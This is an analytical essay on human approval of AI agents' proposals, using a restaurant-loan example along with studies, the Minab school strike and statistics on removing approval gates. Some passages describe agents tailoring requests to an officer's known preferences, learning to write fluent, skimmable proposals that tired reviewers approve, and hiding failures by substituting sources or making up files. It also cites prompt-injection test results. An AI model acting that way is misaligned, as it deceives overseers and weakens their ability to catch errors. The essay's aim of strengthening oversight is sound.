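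The doctors resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgment. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the answer alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Explanations did bring their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. A lender could use that by sending a loan to a second officer when the first is unsure.

Together, the three studies give little reason to expect that an agent's argument will help an officer catch the agent's mistakes. A reason that identifies its source is more useful. If the agent writes "November card sales of $41,000, combined from two merchant accounts" instead of "Strong recovery in autumn sales", the officer can check the accounts and could find that the second one belongs to another restaurant.

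### Facts that only one person has

The officer may have seen something that would expose the error, such as an almost empty dining room in November. Psychologists have long studied why facts like this fail to influence a group's decision. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, most groups chose the strongest candidate. In other groups, each member knew only some of that candidate's strengths. Together the members still had all the facts, but most of these groups chose someone else.

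One cause is simple arithmetic, which Stasser and Titus later set out in a formula. If each person who has a fact mentions it with probability *p*, and *n* people have it, the chance that the fact comes up is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each member has a 40% chance of mentioning a fact they have, a fact that three members have comes up 78% of the time, and a fact that only one member has comes up 40% of the time. The members' initial preferences make this worse, because they are based mostly on the facts everyone has.

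An approval gate probably increases this imbalance. Software fills in the request from the shared model, so the sales figure always appears, while the empty dining room appears only if the officer mentions it. The sales figure may also appear several times, in the summary, the chart, the forecast and a colleague's old note. An officer could easily count these as separate evidence, the mistake the radiologists made in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

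The proposer can also learn the approver's preferences. If a shared model stores officers' past decisions, the agent can see what each officer tends to approve and may write its requests accordingly. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study that used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to test five language models with and without information about the user. The models often agreed with the user more when they had that information. Condensed profiles of the user caused the largest increases in three of the models, while one model showed no significant change. The study examined conversations rather than approval requests, but an agent that knows an officer likes catering contracts could plausibly put them first, and the officer would then see their own preference presented as an independent recommendation.

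### One model in many organisations

The restaurant could ask another lender, whose officers don't know about the first lender's shared model. But if both lenders use the same AI model and buy the same credit data, they may make the same mistake.

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound restaurants. If their errors are unrelated, all three refuse the same sound restaurant in only one case in 1,000. If all three use one model with the same data, they refuse the same restaurants, and one sound restaurant in ten can't borrow from any of them. Each lender's error rate is the same either way, so none would detect the problem from its own records. Shared errors can also harm the lenders. If the model overrates supper clubs, all three will have many bad loans to them at once.

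Economists and computer scientists call it an algorithmic monoculture when many firms rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that a monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the method each firm would otherwise use. Each firm does better by switching to the algorithm, but the firms as a group can do worse because they lose the benefit of making different mistakes.

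Copies of one model can behave very similarly. In November 2026 Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* reported that an experimenter had asked 40 fresh copies of a Claude model for a number from 1 to 100, and all 40 chose 37. When asked for a number that few others would choose, 18 of the 40 chose 60. Those 18 had derived the number from an identifier in their surroundings, which was the same for all of them. Copies that received a private token spread out about as well as dice rolls. Choosing a number is very different from assessing a loan, but the experiment separates the effect of sharing a model from the effect of sharing input, and different input was enough to reduce agreement.

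Giving the copies different opinions may not be enough to make them independent. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) examined whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question on which human researchers had reached different conclusions. Other researchers had found that the humans' own beliefs about immigration explained much of the variation. When two coding agents were told to hold an anti-immigration view, their average estimates hardly moved. That is reassuring if the worry is political bias, but it also suggests that a lender can't get two independent assessments just by telling one copy of an agent to be cautious and another to be bold.

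According to IT之家, Anthropic's researchers warn that many teams using one model with the same default preferences could reach a false consensus, which could even weaken the independence of AI safety reviews. A board that received five reports recommending the same policy might think the policy had strong support, even though all five analysts had followed the same agent. None of these studies measures how often real lenders repeat each other's errors, and differences in lenders' customers, policies and data should reduce the overlap.

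### When sharing is worth the lost independence

A defender of the shared model can reply that an approver who is independent but uninformed is no safeguard. An officer who doesn't know about last year's unpaid loan makes different mistakes from the agent, but also more of them. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues on conflicting figures also suggested that some errors can be found only when one reader has all the evidence.

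The formula shows how large the improvement has to be. Suppose that without the shared model, the agent and the officer use separate records, and each wrongly accepts 20% of bad applications. Their errors are unrelated, so the lender pays out 4% of those applications. The shared model makes both more accurate but raises the correlation to 0.5:

- If each now errs on 10% of bad applications, the lender pays out 5.5%, which is worse than before.
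- If each now errs on 5%, the lender pays out 2.6%, which is better.

The shared model has to bring each error rate below about 7.4% to reduce the number of bad loans. If both rates had started at 10%, it would have to bring them below 2%, so good independent checks are harder to replace than poor ones.

Better information also helps the officer approve sound loans. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applications are bad, the agent proposes all 900 sound ones, and the officer used to refuse 10% of those by mistake. If the shared model halves that rate, the lender makes 45 more sound loans and earns $90,000 from them, at $2,000 each. With error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the lender also makes 1.5 more bad loans, which cost $15,000 at the usual $10,000 each. The shared model is clearly worthwhile here, and would remain so unless each bad loan cost more than $60,000, so independence matters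 most for rare, expensive mistakes.

Evidence from people working with agents is mixed. The analysts who used Claude Code made far fewer serious mistakes than the few who worked without it, and evaluators with AI recommendations outperformed those without. But in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science hiring test, and those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task into parts and examine the agent's output.

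The gain may also differ between reviewers. The Transmitter cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six readers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the calculation because the best reviewers have the most independent judgment to lose.

### Recording a view first

The officer could record a judgment before seeing the agent's. The coin-flip trial gives some idea of how well this would work, because in 38 cases an analyst had taken a side before the agent did. The analyst switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed.

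One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before bringing in the agent. The agent then recommended different options for two of the choices, and the analyst accepted them.

Still, four in ten kept their view when the agent disagreed, while only 14% of all choices went against the agent. Committing to a view might help, or analysts who speak first may be more independent anyway. Nobody assigned them to speak first, and there were only 38 cases. But the agent's position was random, so differences between types of analyst don't fully explain the large effect of its disagreement.

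A record of the officer's first answer is useful even if the officer later changes it. A lender can use it to count how often officers change their answers and check whether the changes were improvements. It can also send cases where the officer and the agent disagree to a second officer instead of letting the agent argue with the first.

Recording a view first keeps the officer's judgement independent of the agent's argument, but that judgement still depends on the same data. If the revenue figure in the shared model is wrong, an officer who reads $41,000 there will form a favourable view of the restaurant before seeing the agent's argument.

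### Arguments for both sides

According to Cornelißen, Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents give the best argument for each option. Turner proposes standing instructions requiring the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. In the trial, the agent rarely gave that explanation, and in 39% of the decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked for alternatives. An officer might consider the slower loan more seriously if the request included a proper case for it.

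The trial didn't test this remedy, and it may not work. The agent would write both arguments, so it could unintentionally make the case for refusal weaker. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, more persuasive text didn't improve people's judgment, and a second persuasive text might not either. Both arguments would also rely on the same record, so the case against the loan might mention the thin margin and the slow season but would still use $41,000 as the November sales figure.

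Two-sided requests therefore suit choices between values, such as the lender's margin against the cooks' wages, better than questions of fact.

### Evidence from outside the shared model

To catch the wrong revenue figure, someone has to compare it with a source that the shared model didn't use. The officer could ask for the restaurant's bank statement or tax return. In the earlier example, the lender paid out 52 of 1,000 bad applications, and 50 of those were due to wrong figures. If an outside document exposed 80% of the wrong figures, the lender would pay out about 12.

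Suppose each comparison takes $25 of an officer's time and the lender gets nine sound applications for every bad one. Checking every loan the agent proposes would cost about $227,000 for each 1,000 bad applications and prevent about $400,000 in losses. The lender could save much of that cost by checking only the loans that would fail if revenue were a third lower.

The source also has to be independent. The bookkeeping file doesn't help if the shared model imported figures from it, and a credit report may repeat what the lender told the credit agency. The owner's word is independent of the database, but the owner has an interest in getting the loan. A bank statement is better if it comes directly from the bank, since the owner could alter a copy.

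Replacing the model that checks the agent's work is less useful if the data stay the same. A model from another company might reason differently about the restaurant, but it would also read $41,000. Using several agents with different information may help more. *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (Jozefiak, 2026) reports a small experiment in which five agents with different roles and information made more accurate forecasts than five clones on nine of the 14 nights. But a base rate that Jozefiak had got wrong by a factor of 15 decided the outcome, and neither group did better than giving the same forecast every time.

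None of these experiments planted a wrong figure in a record that both the proposer and the approver used. A lender could run that test on old loan files by inflating revenue in some of them, having the agent assess each file, and giving officers either the shared model alone or the shared model with a bank statement. It could test the other remedies by asking some officers to record a view first and giving others a two-sided request. The officers' catch rate on the altered files would show which remedies work against errors in the data. The test would need a separate copy of the shared model so that no agent used the inflated revenue for a real loan.

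## How updates to the shared model affect approvals before and after they are given

The shared model keeps changing after the agent drafts a proposal and after the officer approves it, so an approval that was right when given can be out of date by the time the pipeline acts on it.

### The hours between approval and payment

Suppose the agent drafts the restaurant's $20,000 loan at 3:00 in the morning, the officer approves it at 9:00, and the lender sends out the day's payments at 15:00. If relevant facts about the restaurant change at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the chance that nothing changes in *t* hours is *e^(−λt)*, so the chance of at least one change is:

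*1 − e^(−λt)*

At a rate of 0.05 an hour, or one change every 20 hours on average, the chance of at least one change is 26% for the six hours between approval and payment (1 − *e*^−0.3). It is 45% for the twelve hours since the agent drafted the proposal. Real changes come mostly during business hours, so a constant rate probably understates the risk during the day and overstates it at night.

At 11:00, a company that had prepaid $9,000 for a December party at the restaurant cancels and claims its money back. The lender also handles the restaurant's card payments, so the claim reaches the shared model within minutes. The officer had relied on a forecast that the restaurant would have $2,000 to spare at the end of March. With the refund, the restaurant would be $7,000 short. If that raises the chance of default from 5% to 30%, the loan goes from an expected profit of $1,400 to an expected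 loss of $1,600.

The officer made no mistake in approving the loan at 9:00, and the updated shared model is correct at 15:00, but a pipeline that checks only for a valid approval will still pay out the loan.

To prevent this, the pipeline first has to save a snapshot, a fixed copy of the data as it stood when the officer decided. The snapshot needs to include only the values in the approval request, their sources and the version of any model that produced a score, not the whole shared model. The pipeline can then compare the new data with the snapshot. The snapshot also protects the officer if anyone reviews the loan later.

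The pipeline then needs a list of the facts that the approval depends on, and how far each can move before the officer should look again. For the restaurant, the list might be:

| Fact | At 9:00 | Ask again if |
|---|---|---|
| Card sales in the last 30 days | $41,000 | Below $37,000 |
| Open refund claims | None | Above $1,000 in total |
| Oven payment | $5,400, due in April | Due before April |
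| Loans from other lenders | None, according to the owner | Any new loan |
| Account that will receive the money | The restaurant's usual account | Any change |

The last row guards against a thief who waits for the approval and then changes the account number. The agent can draft the list, but the officer should be able to add to it, since only the officer knows which facts decided the approval.

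The pipeline should check the list again immediately before it pays. If it checks at 14:00 for a 15:00 payment, there is a 5% chance that something changes in between, but checking at 14:59 reduces that to about one in 1,200. Programmers call this gap a "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem, and they usually lock the relevant records so that nothing can change between the check and the action. A lender can lock only its own records, so a customer could still cancel a party after the check.

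An expiry time limits the risk that facts nobody listed have changed since the approval. Suppose these facts change at a combined rate of 0.005 changes an hour, and the lender will accept a 10% chance that one of them has changed. The approval should then expire after −ln(0.9) ÷ 0.005, or about 21 hours. Expiry also prevents a payment that failed because of a bank outage from going through a week later under an approval that everyone has forgotten.

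If a listed fact has changed by more than the limit in the table, the pipeline holds the money and returns the loan to the officer for approval. Returning loans after every change would send back 259 of every 1,000. If only one change in five crosses a limit, the number falls to 58, which limits approval fatigue.

The second request should start with what changed: "Refund claim of $9,000 received at 11:00. Forecast for the end of March is now a $7,000 shortage." An officer who gets the full request again may recognise the restaurant's name and approve it from memory. If nobody answers by 15:00, the loan should wait. The lender should also have told the owner at 9:00 that the approval was conditional, because otherwise the owner might promise the money to the cooks.

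### When the model changes and the restaurant doesn't

The restaurant's score can also change when nothing has happened to the restaurant. Suppose the lender installs a new version of its scoring model at noon, and the new version raises the restaurant's estimated chance of default from 5% to 9%. A simple recheck would show the risk as nearly doubled, and the officer might search the restaurant's accounts for a cause and find none.

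The pipeline can separate the two effects by also running the old version on the new data:

| Data | Model version | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Old | 5% |
| 15:00 | Old | 30% |
| 15:00 | New | 26% |

Here the refund claim added 25 percentage points and the new version subtracted four. The split can differ slightly if the pipeline changes the model first and the data second, because a refund claim may affect the two versions differently. This method also requires the lender to keep the old version running, which may be impossible if another company hosts it.

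When a fact about one restaurant changes, the change should go to the officer who knows that restaurant. A change in method affects every pending loan, and sending them all back would give the officers too many requests about a decision that isn't theirs, so the question should go to whoever is responsible for the model. That person could let approved loans go through under the old version and hold only those that the new version puts above the break-even point of one in six. But if the lender replaced the old version because it had a serious fault, still using it for the day's payments would be hard to defend.

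### Old data in a current picture: the Minab strike

A recheck compares the record with an earlier copy, so it can't detect a change in the world that never reached the database. A system can therefore look up to date while relying on very old information. A US strike in Iran shows how much harm this can do.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, but Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

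The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. US officials have confirmed it to several news organisations, and The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images and verified videos that a precision strike damaged the school at about the same time as attacks on the naval base beside it. The school had once been part of that base, but a wall had separated the two since 2015, and the school had its own entrances by early 2016, according to an analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

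The US target database still listed the building as a naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on how this happened. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The satellite images they used were reportedly seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

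The military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes Maven as a program that fuses data and supports decisions, and says it helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. Maven therefore resembles the shared model. It let planners see many sources in one place, but the analyst's note was apparently not among them.

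Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets had repeatedly prompted users to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that users ignored the prompts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. An expiry time works only if it stops the pipeline, and this system, if the sources are right, detected that the intelligence was old but let users continue.

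The role of AI is still in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. Albergotti (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. These sources said the compound was probably on a list of targets that people had compiled over decades, and the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

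Later reports described a larger role for AI in the strike. An unreleased Pentagon review found that reliance on Palantir's system contributed, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gives a similar account and also reports Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, but he didn't claim to have seen the inquiry's findings.

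These accounts are partly compatible. People may have put the school on the list years ago, and Maven may have recommended it in February because it was there. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot tell how much the recommendation influenced the people who approved the strike. It is also unclear whether the commanders used target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

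Several of the failures can't be attributed to AI. The wrong entry and the missing link between the two systems both predated the AI tools. A planner using the same database and paper maps would also have found a naval facility listed. O'Connor compares the strike with the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship with no AI on board that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

AI could still have made reviewers more likely to miss the error. The US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, so this isn't the review time per target, but Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that reviewers have an "exceedingly small" window. The legal site Lawfare argues that bad data probably led to the strike, and that AI lets bad data do harm faster and on a larger scale.

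The safeguards for the loan would not have been enough here, because the list of facts would have included "naval facility" and a recheck a minute before launch would have found the same entry. The system needed a maximum age for the evidence itself. If one site in 50 changes its use each year, seven-year-old images would be out of date for about 13% of sites (1 − *e*^−0.14), however recently someone opened the file.

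It also needed a source outside the database. An internet search might have been enough, since Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public maps and send any mismatch to a person. AI would probably do this well, and it is odd that a military with so many AI tools apparently had none for the job. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get such features because they rarely ask for them.

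### Approvals as precedents

Lewis also thinks that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards." A shared model makes these checks more important because it stores each approval, which the agent may use in later decisions.

The restaurant's loan could become a misleading precedent. The officer approves it at 9:00 and writes "steady sales, oven not due until April". At 15:00 the pipeline holds the payment, and the officer refuses the loan because of the refund. If the store of past decisions keeps only the first answer, an agent that searches it next winter for similar restaurants will find the $20,000 approval but not the refusal. The store should keep the whole sequence, and later add whether the lender paid and whether the borrower repaid.

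The agent can also count one judgment several times. Suppose one officer studies a supper club carefully and lends to it. The agent cites that loan in its next nine proposals for supper clubs, and the officers approve them mainly because of the citation. The store now contains ten approvals, but only one person has thought about how supper clubs work. An approval that relied on an earlier one should link to it, so that the agent can count the ten as a single judgment.

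### Approvals as training data

A company can also train the next version of its agent on approvals, treating approved proposals as good examples and rejected ones as bad. This works only if officers read what they approve. Suppose the agent proposes 1,050 loans, 50 of them bad. One officer reads every request, stops 60% of the bad loans and wrongly refuses 5% of the sound ones. Another, equally skilled, reads only one request in five and approves the rest unread.

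| | Reads every request | Reads one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Sound loans approved | 950 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 |
| Bad loans approved | 20 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Overall approval rate | 92% | 98% |

In the log, the second officer seems to agree with the agent more often. Training the agent on the second officer's answers would teach it that 44 of its 50 mistakes were good proposals.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the effect can reinforce itself. Tired reviewers tend to approve proposals that are fluent and easy to skim. An agent trained on their approvals would learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careless approval even easier. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer wants careful approval but measures only whether reviewers approve. The agent could also learn which problems reviewers overlook, and Mitchell and colleagues cite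 research in which agents hid their failures by substituting sources or making up files.

They present the loop as a risk and don't document a case of it, but they also cite evidence that people prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them, which makes its parts plausible. The strength of the effect at a lender would depend on how much of the agent's training comes from officers' clicks. Training based mostly on whether borrowers repaid would reward the agent much less for pleasing the officers.

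Mitchell and colleagues propose auditing approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight is. A lender could plant bad loans, as in the earlier section on catching errors, and train only on approvals from officers who catch most of them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers show signs of fatigue. This could reveal an agent that had adapted to tired officers, but nobody seems to have tried it at a real approval gate.

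### Outcomes that nobody observes

Repayment is a better measure than approval, but the lender observes it only for loans it makes. Suppose 100 supper clubs apply. The officers approve ten whose owners they know well and refuse the other 90, and all ten loans are repaid. The shared model now shows a 100% repayment rate for supper clubs. Without information on how the officers chose, the agent may propose loans to the next 90 clubs that apply. If the lender makes those loans and 30% default, it loses an average of $1,600 per loan, or $144,000 in all.

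Mistaken refusals are even harder to find. If the officers had refused all 100 supper clubs, the lender would have no evidence of whether such clubs repay their loans, and a model trained on its records might keep refusing them for years.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. More data of the same kind doesn't solve it, because the lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approves. The lender could instead make small loans to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. At a tenth of the usual size, a loan to a supper club with a 30% chance of default loses $160 on average. Fifty of them would cost about $8,000 and produce about 15 defaults, which is enough to show that the first ten clubs were unusual. Even a small loan can hurt an owner who can't repay it, so the lender should forgive the debt if the loan was purely an experiment. The method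 is unacceptable when a mistake could kill someone.

### When a good record justifies removing a gate

After a few thousand approvals without a known error, someone at the lender will ask why an officer still has to approve the agent's loans. Statistics can give part of the answer. If the agent errs on a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

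*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n*

A clean record over 3,000 loans suggests an error rate of at most 0.1%, which is the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three. In the earlier calculation, an attentive officer's review was worth its cost only if the chance of error was above 0.37%. So the record seems to justify removing the gate.

But the lender knows only that its officers found no errors. If they catch a share *q* of errors, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*qn*). At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, the bound rises to about 0.74%. That is above 0.37%, so the lender can no longer rule out an error rate high enough to make attentive review worthwhile. It would need about 22,000 clean approvals from such officers to bring the bound back to 0.1%.

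Even so, the lender shouldn't keep the gate as it is. A review by an officer who catches only 13.6% of errors is worth its cost only when the chance of error is at least about 1.6%. The inattention that makes the agent's record hard to trust also makes the gate nearly useless. The lender should improve the officers' reviews or replace them with an automated check, and in the meantime have someone carefully audit past approvals. If the auditors catch 90% of errors, 900 clean audits lower the bound to 0.37%, which makes them better evidence than 3,000 ordinary approvals.

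The bound also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. If only 30 of the 3,000 loans went to supper clubs, the bound for supper clubs is about 10%. If all 3,000 loans came from one good summer, they include few of the conditions that make restaurants default. A new version of the agent may also make different mistakes, so its count should restart from zero, or at least from a fresh test on old cases.

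The rule of three applies only to independent trials. Anthropic commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its recent models in Claude Code's auto mode, which would give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. But the 720 attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios. If repetitions of one scenario nearly always end the same way, the test has effectively only 72 independent trials, and the bound is about 4%. Real attackers also look for whatever works, so their success rate could be higher than in any fixed set of scenarios.

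Even a low error rate may be too high. A lender that makes 200 loans a day with an error rate of 0.1% makes a bad loan about every five days. The lender can accept errors that often for $20,000 loans, but not for commands that could wipe its customer database.

### How people loosen permissions in practice

The 2026 Singapore Consensus proposes relaxing human approval as agents prove reliable. This is sensible if reliability is judged by something like the calculation above, with a separate count for each kind of action and a measured catch rate.

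Users of coding agents don't seem to work this way. Nearly all Claude Code users who had written their own allow rules by June 2026 had made them very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of active command-line users allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much. The share of users with hand-written rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

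Some of these users may have had good reasons to turn off the checks, such as running the agent on a disposable machine with no passwords on it. Anthropic doesn't report how many were in that position, or how many harmless requests people had answered before they clicked "don't ask again". But someone who clicks after 20 requests without a problem has shown only that the error rate is probably below 14%, assuming they would have noticed a problem. The breadth of the rules also suggests that people wanted the interruptions to stop, since a developer who had learned that the agent runs one test script safely could have allowed only that script.

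Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default is closer to the approach in the Consensus, because the company ran tests first and replaced the person with an automated check. It also left the setting optional for business customers at first, so that their administrators could review it. The company also had a commercial reason to loosen approvals, because it found that business users of auto mode completed about 25% more code changes.

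The lender can keep permissions from gradually loosening by deciding in advance what would justify removing the gate and when to restore it. For example, it might require 900 clean audits before removing the gate for ordinary restaurant loans, and restore it whenever the agent's version changes.

The lender should also keep reviewing a random sample, because without the gate it no longer collects the evidence that justified removing it. Suppose careful reviewers check ten of the 200 loans each day and catch 90% of the errors in them. If the agent's error rate jumped to 2%, they would take five or six days on average to find the first bad loan, and by then the lender would have made about 22. Checking 20 loans a day would halve that number, and the lender can compare the cost of the extra reviewing with the bad loans it would prevent.
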